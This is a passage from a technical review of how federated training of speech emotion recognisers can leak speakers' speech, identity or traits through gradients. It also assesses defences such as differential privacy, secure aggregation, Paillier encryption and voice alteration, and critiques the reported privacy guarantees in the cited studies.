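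Local steps blur the result further because the errors change whenever the model does, and the server receives only the total change. If the server receives only an average over clients, the utterances from all of them are mixed together.

Each unit mixes the same utterances differently, so with enough units the mixtures usually determine the utterances' span, which is the set of all lists of numbers that can be made by scaling and adding their features. This only works if there are fewer utterances than units and fewer utterances than features.

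The classifier that Feng and colleagues attacked has 256 units in its first layer, and a CREMA-D client in their set-up trains on about 42 utterances. Because the encoder is frozen, an utterance has the same features at every local step, so even a full local pass stays below the limit of 256. An average over seven clients would cover about 294 utterances and exceed it.

### From a gradient to a sound

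Li, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, attacked a keyword spotter, not an emotion recogniser. It was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers that classified clips as one of ten words, such as "yes" and "stop". Each update came from one local step on a single one-second clip. This is an easy case for the attacker, who has about 1.6 million gradient values from which to recover a 32-by-32 grid of features.

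The attack first reconstructs the features through a search that takes 8,000 steps from each of two starting points. It then uses standard signal processing to turn the features into a waveform. A Mel-spectrogram leaves out the exact timing of the waves, so an algorithm has to estimate it.

The table shows the average results for 400 clips. PESQ rates sound quality from −0.5 to 4.5, and STOI measures intelligibility, where 1 is the best score. For comparison, the table also includes results for waveforms that Li and colleagues made from the true features. The last column shows how often a speaker verification model matched the recovered clip to the original speaker.

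| Features | PESQ, true features | PESQ, from gradient | STOI, true features | STOI, from gradient | Speaker matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-spectrogram | 2.11 | 2.04 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 90.5% |
| MFCC | 2.10 | 1.39 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 2.5% |

With Mel-spectrograms, the search recovered the features almost perfectly, and nearly all the remaining distortion came from the conversion to sound. (The text puts the waveform's mean squared error below 0.001, but the table of results gives 0.0095.)

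With MFCCs, the attack failed in the first stage, but this doesn't show that MFCCs are safe. The typical error was about 75 per coefficient, and 8,000 steps of roughly 0.01 can move a value by only about 80, so the search settings may have been unsuitable.

*How to Recover Long Audio Sequences Through Gradient Inversion Attack* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2025) describes a newer attack that recovers longer speech by dividing spectrograms into segments. The attack reconstructed clips of up to 139 seconds from the gradients of small convolutional networks. It also recovered batches of 16 clips from two collections of recorded speech. Transcripts of the recovered clips differed from those of the originals by 19% of words in one collection and 41% in the other.

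If the experiments followed the published objective, the batch results overstate what a server could do. The objective includes a term that compares the reconstruction with the true spectrogram, which a real attacker wouldn't have. It also computes the client's gradient from the segments the attacker chose, as if the client had trained on them.

The closest test on emotion recognition used a different technique, model inversion. *Balancing Privacy and Accuracy in Federated Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Mohammadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) started from a list of zeros and searched for Emo-Base features that a client's model would confidently assign to a chosen emotion. The test used CREMA-D with one speaker per client. Without any defence, the mean squared error against the client's real features was 1.02.

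The paper gives no baseline for guessing. If the researchers rescaled the features to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, as is common, the zeros the attack started from would already have had an error of about 1, and the attack would have achieved nothing. Even a perfect result would have been a list of statistics, not a recording. The experiment therefore shows neither that emotion recognisers leak speech nor that they are safe from gradient inversion.

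### Words in the output layer

Speech recognisers have a weakness that emotion recognisers lack, because their training labels are the words spoken. *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2021) recovered the set of word pieces in an utterance using only the update to the model's last layer. The test covered 402 short audiobook utterances from LibriSpeech and a model with a vocabulary of 16,000 word pieces. The recovered set was exactly right for 98.8% of utterances with an untrained model and 93.3% after 10,000 training steps.

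Batches of eight utterances didn't weaken the attack, but after eight local training steps it recovered the exact set of word pieces only 16% of the time. Dang and colleagues then used the word pieces to narrow a gradient search for the full sentence. Early in training, this search recovered the exact transcript for 52% of utterances in one run and 97.5% in the best of five.

An emotion recogniser's output layer has a unit for each emotion and none for words. An attacker can learn from it how often a client's clips are angry, but has to recover the input to learn what was said.

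### Identifying the speaker

An attacker might identify a speaker from a reconstruction too poor to listen to. *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2021), another study of speech recognition, reconstructed MFCCs from a gradient and compared them with five public recordings of each of 2,484 people. This identified the right speaker for 34% of 600 utterances, compared with 42% using the original MFCCs and 0.04% by guessing. Each reconstruction took three to six hours on one graphics processor.

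They also tested larger batches and more local steps on 200 clips of one to two seconds:

| Source of the update | Right speaker named (%) |
|---|---|
| One clip, one step | 40 |
| Two clips, one step | 37 |
| Four clips, one step | 19 |
| Eight clips, one step | 5 |
| One clip, two steps | 26.5 |
| One clip, eight steps | 24.5 |

This attack would probably fail with the batch size of 20 common in emotion recognition. The results for several steps are less informative about FedAvg, because the client reused the same clip at every step. Dang and colleagues also searched less thoroughly in those tests to save time, which may explain part of the drop.

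Two of their assumptions help the attacker: that the model is untrained, and that the attacker knows the clip's transcript and length. Without the transcript, the reconstruction failed. An emotion recogniser would be easier to attack in this respect, since the label is one of only a few emotions.

An attacker can also recognise a speaker without reconstructing anything. Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models*, tested whether an attacker could tell that two updates came from the same person. Each update came from about four minutes of one TED speaker's speech. They ran each updated model on 32 minutes of unrelated speech, measured how its hidden layers' outputs differed from those of the shared model, and compared these differences across updates.

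The attack's equal error rate was 0.86% at the first hidden layer, meaning it missed 0.86% of true pairs and wrongly matched 0.86% of pairs from different people. The rate was 20.5% at the top layer. A trained neural network reached 1.94% using the fifth layer.

*A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the first layer also leaked most in the gender attack on emotion recognisers. But Tomashenko and colleagues suggest that their own first-layer result might be due to their inputs, which included i-vectors (numerical summaries of a speaker's voice). The two updates from one speaker may also have come from the same talk, so their attack could have been recognising the microphone and room as well as the voice.

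An error rate of 0.86% is low enough to link updates within a small group, but in a service with 10,000 other users it would produce about 86 false matches for each person. Linking matters most when a service removes account names from updates, because otherwise the server already knows who sent them. An attacker could also train the shared model on someone's public recordings and compare the result with anonymous updates, but the study did not test that.

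### Was this person or recording in the training data?

Membership inference can target one recording or a whole person. *SLMIA-SR* (2023), a study of speaker-recognition models, defines the second kind as an attacker using recordings of a person to try to tell whether the model was trained on that person's voice, even if none of those recordings were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) cites attacks at both levels.

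Whether someone took part in training can itself be sensitive. For example, a person whose voice helped train a depression monitor may have been a patient. The server normally knows who its clients are, so outsiders and other clients have more to learn than the server does from an attack that reveals who took part.

An attacker who has a recording can test whether a client trained on it by computing its features and checking whether they lie in the span of the client's features, which the update reveals. The features of an unrelated recording almost never would. This follows from the algebra, but nobody appears to have tried it on an emotion recogniser. Rounding errors could spoil the test, and so could rescaling each speaker's features, since the attacker wouldn't know the scale.

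A finished model can also leak its training data. *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and Beaufays, 2022) describes a fill-in-the-blank method that extracted names in the training data from a trained speech recogniser, without access to any updates. An emotion recogniser outputs only probabilities for a few emotions, so it can't complete a sentence in this way.

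### Would attacks on transformers work on speech?

Speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper are transformers, and researchers already use federated learning to train them for speech recognition. In one test in *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR* (2026), a model with a Whisper encoder had a word error rate of 18.7% with federated training and 17.5% with pooled training. However, the strongest recent attacks on transformers recover text rather than speech.

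Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, used the fact that a transformer layer multiplies its inputs by weight matrices. If $Z$ contains one row for each word piece in the batch and $Q = ZW_Q$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

An attacker can compute the span of the rows of $Z$ from the gradient if the number of rows is smaller than the layer's width and the errors are independent. The attacker then searches for inputs that lie in this span at several layers and replaces each one with the nearest entry in the vocabulary. In an attack on a text encoder with 16 passages per batch, the recovered text overlapped with about 60% of the original word pieces. The attacker knew the number of passages and their lengths.

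The algebra applies equally to speech, but the limit on length is tighter. The wav2vec 2.0 Base encoder has a width of 768 and produces about 50 rows per second, so it reaches the limit after about 15 seconds of audio. A three-second utterance has about 150 rows, well below the limit, but a batch of 20 has about 3,000, which is above it. Training with LoRA reveals even less to this attack. The first LoRA matrix has only eight columns, so its gradient can reveal at most eight directions, far fewer than the number of rows in a three-second utterance.

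Speech also has no vocabulary that an attacker could use to correct small errors in a reconstruction. This rules out methods that test each possible word piece, but it doesn't rule out reconstruction, since images can be reconstructed without a vocabulary. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) describes gradient search as more effective on continuous data such as images than on text. The paper's attack recovered up to 92.9% of the training text. In a wav2vec 2.0 model, an attacker who recovered the transformer's inputs would still have to invert the encoder's convolutional layers to recover the audio.

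Attacks could be easier when a client takes part in many rounds. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage accumulated over several rounds among the newer threats. A CREMA-D client in the simulations takes part about 20 times with the same clips, so the server gets about 20 different mixtures of them. No one seems to have tested a multi-round attack on a speech encoder.

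### What a summary leaves out

Many emotion recognisers average the encoder's output over an utterance before classifying it. This reduces a three-second utterance from about 150 lists of 768 numbers to one list. If only the classifier is trained, even perfect gradient inversion recovers only that averaged list, not the original lists or the audio.

Words depend on the order of sounds, and averaging removes the order. Traits survive because a voice stays much the same throughout an utterance. As a simplified model, suppose the encoder's output at time $t$ is $v + c_t$, where $v$ depends on the voice and $c_t$ on the sound being spoken. The average over $T$ time steps is

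$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v + c_t) = v + \bar{c}$$

Averaging keeps the voice in full but merges the sounds into their average, $\bar{c}$. Researchers use such averages to measure how well an encoder captures identity. For example, *Dropout Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning of Transformer Encoder Speech Representation* (2021) uses predicting the speaker from an utterance's averaged vector as one of its standard tests. The gender attack on emotion recognisers also succeeded with averaged features.

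The protection for words has limits. An attacker who suspects one of a few fixed phrases could compute the average for each and pick the closest. Real encoders also let each output depend on neighbouring sounds, so some information about order may survive. A recogniser that trains directly on Mel-spectrograms, like the one Tsouvalas and colleagues used for emotion, does not start from such an average, and its gradients come from the kind of features that the keyword-spotting attack turned back into speech.

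## How well do the defences work, and what do they cost?

Clients can add noise to their updates, encrypt them, or alter the speech they train on. In the best-documented test, noise reduced the accuracy of gender inference almost to chance and lowered the emotion recogniser's UAR by about two points. However, the attack model had apparently not been trained on noisy updates, and the formal privacy guarantee for the noise is very weak. Encryption hardly changes accuracy, but it is slow and does not hide the combined update from everyone.

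### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much a random procedure's output can depend on any one piece of data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one unit, such as one recording. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

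If δ is zero, an attacker guessing which of two equally likely datasets produced an output can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time, which is 73% for ε = 1, 99.3% for ε = 5 and 99.995% for ε = 10. A small ε therefore protects against every attack. An ε of 10 guarantees almost no protection, although real attacks may be much less accurate than the limit allows. A nonzero δ raises the limit somewhat.

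If each client adds the noise on its own device (local differential privacy), the protection also applies to the server. The client first clips its gradient $g$, shrinking it if its length exceeds a threshold $C$:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g \rVert / C)}$$

With $C = 0.25$, a gradient of length 1 shrinks to a quarter of its size. The client then adds a random number to every parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

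$$\sigma_k = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2qT\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{2\eta C}{|D_k|}$$

Here $q$ is the share of clients that train in each round, $T$ the number of rounds, $\eta$ the learning rate and $|D_k|$ the number of clips on client $k$. The sensitivity $\Delta$ is the most that changing one clip can alter the client's parameters.

Feng and colleagues (2022) used this formula, which comes from Wei, Li and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, also showed that there is a best number of rounds for a given ε, because more rounds improve the model but require more noise in each update. Cutting training from 200 rounds to 50 would halve the noise, which could help emotion classifiers because they seem to need relatively few rounds.

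### Noise against the gender attack

Feng and colleagues trained emotion recognisers with FedAvg at four noise levels and ran their gender attack on one random update at a time. Each cell in the table gives the emotion UAR, then the gender UAR, in per cent. Guessing would score 25% for emotion and 50% for gender.

| Corpus and features | No noise | ε = 50 | ε = 25 | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
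| IEMOCAP, Emo-Base | 61.6 / 82.5 | 60.7 / 51.7 | 58.5 / 50.5 | 59.6 / 50.2 | 54.5 / 50.0 |
| IEMOCAP, APC | 63.4 / 90.7 | 61.5 / 60.4 | 60.6 / 53.2 | 60.0 / 51.9 | 54.6 / 48.9 |
| CREMA-D, Emo-Base | 66.3 / 80.1 | 64.1 / 69.3 | 64.5 / 58.6 | 63.0 / 52.2 | 61.6 / 50.1 |
| CREMA-D, APC | 66.2 / 78.4 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 65.2 / 53.9 | 64.8 / 50.0 | 63.2 / 50.0 |
| MSP-Improv, Emo-Base | 47.0 / 89.1 | 47.1 / 62.2 | 46.1 / 53.8 | 46.2 / 50.6 | 43.5 / 49.3 |
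| MSP-Improv, APC | 51.1 / 93.2 | 51.3 / 59.5 | 50.7 / 52.1 | 48.7 / 49.8 | 45.6 / 50.0 |

At ε = 10, the average UAR fell from 85.7% to 50.8% for gender inference and by 2.2 points for emotion recognition. On IEMOCAP with APC features, for example, gender inference fell from 90.7% to 51.9% and emotion recognition from 63.4% to 60.0%. Lowering ε to 5 increased the average loss in emotion recognition to 5.4 points but did not weaken the attack further.

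A server receives every update that a client sends. Averaging 20 updates makes the noise about 4.5 times smaller but keeps any trace of the speaker's gender. Using all of a client's updates, the attack's score recovered to as much as 82.3% at ε = 50 and also improved greatly at ε = 25, but it improved little at ε = 10 and ε = 5. Of the values tested, ε = 10 therefore gave the best balance against this particular attack.

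Defending against other attacks may require different amounts of noise. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs training samples even when clients clip their gradients and add noise.

### What the guarantee promises

Feng and colleagues set δ to 0.5, which is extremely high. A client that tossed a coin and sent the server its raw recordings on heads and nothing on tails would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.5. Researchers usually keep δ far below one divided by the number of records, which is about 0.02 for a CREMA-D client with 42 training clips. By the formula, a typical δ of 0.00001 needs about 4.1 times as much noise as δ = 0.5 does for the same ε.

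The formula also fails at δ = 0.5. The proof by Wei and colleagues uses a number $\lambda$ that has to be positive. Substituting their noise formula gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} - \frac{1}{2}$$

With δ = 0.5, this is negative for any ε above 2.8, including all four values in the experiment. For a client that takes part in 20 rounds, the exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives a δ of about 0.998 at ε = 10, so the noise guarantees almost no privacy.

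The term "user-level" is misleading too. Both papers define neighbouring datasets as differing by one sample, so the guarantee covers a change to one clip, not to everything a user has recorded. Gender affects all of a person's clips, so hiding any one clip does not hide the person's gender. Protecting the whole client would require replacing $\Delta$ with $2\eta C$. For a client with 42 clips, that is 42 times as much noise, or about 170 times as much with δ = 0.00001.

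*VoxGuard* (2025), a framework for measuring privacy in speech, defines attribute privacy, which fits this threat better. It requires the distribution of outputs to stay nearly the same when one trait of a speaker, such as gender, changes and the others stay fixed.

Even the privacy guarantee for a single recording depends on how the client clips its gradients. Wei and colleagues clip each sample's gradient separately, which limits that sample's influence on the average. The algorithm in Feng and colleagues' paper clips only the client's combined gradient. One unusual recording could still completely change the direction of that gradient, so dividing the sensitivity by the number of recordings is not justified.

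The experiment also seems to have used more noise than the formula gives. For a CREMA-D client at ε = 25, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.0000013, but the study reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 to 21 decibels for the model's parameters. If the parameters were about as large as standard starting values, the noise must have been roughly 2,000 times what the formula gives. Leaving the learning rate of 0.0005 out of the calculation would produce a 2,000-fold difference. The values of ε in the table are therefore best read as labels for different amounts of noise. The measured trade-off between emotion and gender recognition may still be sound.

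### Would a better attacker get through?

The attack model had apparently never been trained on noisy updates. Feng and colleagues trained it for their 2021 study, and their description of that training does not mention noise. The 2022 study calls the model "pre-trained" and describes no retraining.

Several of the attack model's scores are exactly 50.0%, which is what a classifier gets if it gives everyone the same answer. The noise may have made the updates so different from the model's training data that the attack stopped working, even if the updates still contained information about gender. An attacker who knows the learning rate and batch size, as this study assumes, would probably also know the noise settings. They could then add the same noise during shadow training and regain some accuracy.

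Research on anonymised speech gives another reason to expect this. In *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) call an attacker "ignorant" if it compares anonymised speech with original recordings, and they describe resistance to such an attacker as necessary but not sufficient for privacy. An informed attacker first anonymises its reference recordings in the same way. In *VoxGuard*, informed attackers were orders of magnitude more successful than ignorant ones when false alarms had to be rare, even though their average error rates were similar. The gender attack on noisy updates was closer to an ignorant attack.

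### Lower stated values of ε

Two later studies report much stronger guarantees with little loss of accuracy, but neither guarantee holds up well.

In their 2023 study of local noise, Mohammadi and colleagues trained on CREMA-D with FedSGD and Emo-Base features, using one actor per client. To limit the damage from noise, the server filled half of the 50 places in each round with the clients that had the most data and chose the rest at random. With δ = 0.00001 and 50 rounds of training, they got these results:

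| Noise scale σ | Stated ε | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 54 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 64 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 67 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 69 |
| 1 | 9.69 | 70 |

Mohammadi and colleagues recommend σ = 3, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise as a multiple of the clipping threshold. This gives an ε of 1.92 and an accuracy of 67%. The reported values of ε fit a calculation in which each step uses about 20% of the data, but the paper does not explain that rate. With batches of 20 and about 42 clips per client, the rate would be nearly 50%, and ε at σ = 3 would be about 5. Training for 200 rounds instead of 50 would roughly double ε again.

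Mohammadi and colleagues also report that client selection, which picks clients with more data more often, raised accuracy from 60% to 70% at σ = 1. The size of this gain is surprising, because CREMA-D actors recorded almost equal numbers of clips. Selection made no significant difference without noise. They acknowledge that taking part more often exposes clients with more data to greater risk.

The defence was tested with the paper's own model inversion attack, which may have recovered nothing even without noise. With σ = 1 and the clipping threshold from the accuracy tests, the reconstruction error was 1.03, compared with 1.02 without noise, so the setting with the highest recognition accuracy gave no measurable protection. With σ = 3 the error rose to 9.19, but this increase does not show how much information the noise removed.

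FedEmoNet, by Tawfik and colleagues, has the strongest stated privacy guarantee, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. They report 98.5% accuracy with this protection, 0.57 points lower than without it. In their membership inference tests, the protection reduced the attack's area under the curve from 0.65–0.82 to 0.51–0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The stated noise is too small for that guarantee. The paper gives a noise scale of 1.07, but the standard formula it appears to use gives

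$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} = 4.84$$

Even this larger value covers only one round, but each client sends 30 updates. With a scale of 1.07, ε would be about 4 for one round and 34 for all of training.

It is also doubtful that the model was trained with this noise. The network has 2.34 million parameters, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.07 to each would produce a change about 1,600 times as long as the largest clipped gradient. A model would be very unlikely to keep 98.5% accuracy with that much noise. A possible explanation is that, in the printed algorithm, the client calculates a noisy gradient but then sends the server its ordinary trained parameters, which contain no noise. If the code did the same, the clients had no differential privacy.

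### Hiding individual updates from the server

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any of them separately. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have changes of +0.10, −0.10 and +0.04 for one parameter. A and B share the number 0.7, A and C share −0.2, and B and C share 0.5. They send:

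- A: $0.10 + 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.60$
- B: $-0.10 - 0.7 + 0.5 = -0.30$
- C: $0.04 + 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.26$

The random numbers cancel, so the messages add up to 0.04, the same as the original changes. For FedAvg, each client first multiplies its update by its number of clips. Accuracy is essentially unchanged, but the clients need extra messages to agree on the random numbers and a way to continue if a phone drops out.

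The sum of the updates and the finished model remain visible. If the server cooperates with every client but one, it can subtract their updates from the sum and recover the remaining client's update. Feng and colleagues point out that earlier researchers carried out membership attacks on combined updates. Feng and colleagues' own gender attack used updates from single clients, so it does not show how much an average over seven or 100 people would hide.

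Secure aggregation can also let each client add less noise. Because the server sees only the sum of their updates, the clients can share the noise between them, and the amount each must add falls by a factor of the square root of the number of clients. With 100 clients, each adds a tenth as much. Wei and colleagues describe earlier work that combined secure aggregation and noise in this way, but it required more communication and computing.

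Homomorphic encryption achieves a similar result by letting the server calculate with encrypted numbers. In the Paillier scheme, a client encrypts a number $m$ as

$$E(m) = g^m r^n \bmod n^2$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes, $g$ is part of the public key and $r$ is a fresh random number. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the originals. With the toy key $n = 15$ and $g = 16$, for example, 2 can become 158 and 3 can become 154. Their product modulo 225 is 32, which decrypts to 5.

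*Secure and Efficient Federated Learning by Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Gradient Pruning* (Mohammadi, Sinaei and colleagues, 2023) tested Paillier encryption on CREMA-D. To reduce the work, each client removed a fixed percentage of the smallest gradient values in each layer before encrypting. The table gives message sizes and times for a 1,024-bit key. The times appear to be for one update on a laptop processor.

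| What the client sends | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Message (MB) | Encryption and decryption (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted gradient | 72.90 | 64.84 | 2.18 | None |
| Encrypted gradient | 72.87 | 64.81 | 53.8 | 242 |
| Encrypted, 40% removed | 71.55 | 62.54 | 32.7 | 211 |
| Encrypted, 80% removed | 69.89 | 58.39 | 11.3 | 188 |

Encryption alone leaves accuracy almost unchanged but makes messages 25 times larger. Removing 80% of the gradient shrinks the encrypted messages to about five times their unencrypted size and saves less than a quarter of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues call the effect on accuracy minor, but the F1 score fell by 6.5 points, more than twice as much as accuracy, probably because the model got worse at recognising the rarer emotions.

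The keys are also too short by current standards. An ordinary computer can break keys of 128 or 256 bits within minutes, and researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999. The US government now recommends at least 2,048 bits. Increasing the key length from 512 to 1,024 bits made encryption and decryption about five times slower, so a 2,048-bit key would probably take at least 20 minutes per unpruned update.

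The clients need a common private key so that the server can add their encrypted updates and every client can decrypt the combined gradient. If one client gives the key to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's updates. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest a scheme in which all participating devices have to cooperate to decrypt anything, but leave it to future work. Pruning might also leak information, because different clients remove different values and the server has to know which positions remain to add them up. If clients send those positions unencrypted, the pattern could reveal something about their speech.

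### Changing the voice before training

A client can also disguise a trait in its recordings and train on the altered speech. Tan and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024, called Property-Indistinguishability (Pro-Ind):

1. A network turns a clip into an embedding that represents one property, such as gender.
2. The client compares it with embeddings of clips from a public dataset and picks one at random, favouring similar ones.
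3. A speech synthesiser combines the chosen embedding with the original clip to make a new one.
4. The client trains the emotion recogniser on the new clip.

If the original embedding is $c_0$, the probability of picking $\tilde{c}$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon d(\tilde{c}, c_0)}$, where $d$ is the angular distance between the two. A small ε makes the choice almost random, while a large ε keeps the voice close to the original.

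Tan and colleagues compared three defences: Pro-Ind, noise added to updates, and a method that replaces the whole voiceprint instead of one property. They used CREMA-D and values of ε from 1 to 50. Without a defence, inference of gender, age and race had success rates of 82% to 86%. They report that Pro-Ind protected best against this inference. The two methods that alter the voice reduced emotion recognition only slightly, whereas noise on updates reduced it considerably at small ε.

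The comparison is not fair, because ε means something different for each method. When noise is added to updates, ε is supposed to cover a change of one clip over all of training. In Pro-Ind, ε applies to each clip separately and is multiplied by the distance between the original embeddings. A client with 42 clips makes 42 random choices, which together reveal more than a single choice does. Pro-Ind's proof also omits the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Including it doubles the exponent, so the guarantee is only half as strong as stated.

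Tsaprazlis and colleagues point out that scaling the guarantee by distance also gives the weakest protection to people with distinctive voices, who are the easiest to identify. Their own method also replaces a speaker's embedding with one from a public pool, but its guarantee is the same for every pair of speakers. For speaker identity, it achieved the same measured privacy as adding noise to the embedding, at a much smaller ε. However, their synthesiser uses only the new embedding and a transcript, so its speech would probably lose much of the tone that an emotion recogniser needs.

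Disguising one trait also leaves others exposed. Tan and colleagues found that disguising age or race gave poor protection against gender inference. A user would have to choose in advance which traits to hide, and disguising several might distort the emotion in the recording. Software may still detect a disguised trait. In *VoxGuard*, simple attacks recovered gender and accent from anonymised speech with near-perfect accuracy.

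*Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Attribute Inference Attack for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes a related approach that does not alter the recordings. Its network filters out sensitive information and focuses on features that convey emotion.

### Fast devices lose more privacy

Each noisy update reveals a little more about a client's data, so the client's ε grows with the number of updates it sends. Mohammadi and colleagues measured this growth under FedAvg and FedAsync on their 2025 test bed of five unequal devices. FedAsync trained up to ten times faster but took far more updates from the fast devices. The table gives the stated ε at δ = 0.00001 and the percentage points of accuracy lost through noise. The FedAsync results are from the setting that most favoured fast devices.

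| Noise scale σ | FedAvg, all devices | FedAsync, fastest device | FedAsync, slowest device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.55 / 6.0 | 35.12 / 5.9 | 6.79 / 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 6.01 / 7.9 | 7.50 / 8.0 | 1.05 / 11.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 / 9.5 | 4.78 / 10.0 | 0.33 / 14.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.56 / 11.5 | 3.63 / 12.6 | 0.14 / 16.1 |

Mohammadi and colleagues say the fastest device had up to five times the privacy loss of the slowest. That is correct for the least noise, but at σ = 2 the fastest device's ε was 26 times the slowest's. The slowest device had more privacy but lost more accuracy, because its rare updates had little influence on the shared model. Giving each update less weight narrowed the gap at σ = 0.5 to about 2.5 times but slowed training. They also suggest adding more noise on devices that send updates often.

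The true values of ε are probably higher than reported for every device. A client takes seven or eight noisy steps in each round, one for each batch, but the printed algorithm adds to its privacy total only once per round. Counting every step would raise ε for FedAvg at σ = 1 from 6 to about 22. The ranking of the devices would stay the same, since the error affects them all.

### Comparing the defences

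The costs in this table come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | What it hides | From whom | Cost in accuracy | Cost in computing and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on updates, ε = 10 (Feng and colleagues) | Gender, against an attack not adapted to noise | Anyone who sees the updates, including the server | 0.8 to 3.4 points of UAR | Very little |
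| Noise with client selection, σ = 3 (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Single clips, with a doubtful value of ε | Anyone who sees the updates | About 4 to 7 points | Very little |
| Noise in FedEmoNet (Tawfik and colleagues) | Unclear, as the clients may have sent updates without noise | Unclear | 0.57 points, as reported | Very little |
| Noise with FedAvg on unequal devices, σ = 1 (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Single clips, with ε probably understated | Anyone who sees the updates | 7.9 points | Long waits for slow devices |
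| Secure aggregation | Individual updates, but not their sum | The server, unless it cooperates with all the other clients | Almost none | Extra messages and handling of dropouts |
| Paillier encryption, 1,024 bits (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Individual updates and their sum | The server, unless a client shares the key | 0.03 points | 25 times the traffic and about 4 minutes per update |
| Paillier encryption with 80% of the gradient removed (Mohammadi and colleagues) | The same, except possibly which values remain | The server, unless a client shares the key | 3.0 points, or 6.5 points of F1 | 5 times the traffic and about 3 minutes per update |
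| Voice alteration with Pro-Ind (Tan and colleagues) | One chosen trait, less well for distinctive voices | Anyone who sees the updates | Marginal, as reported | Speech synthesis for every clip |
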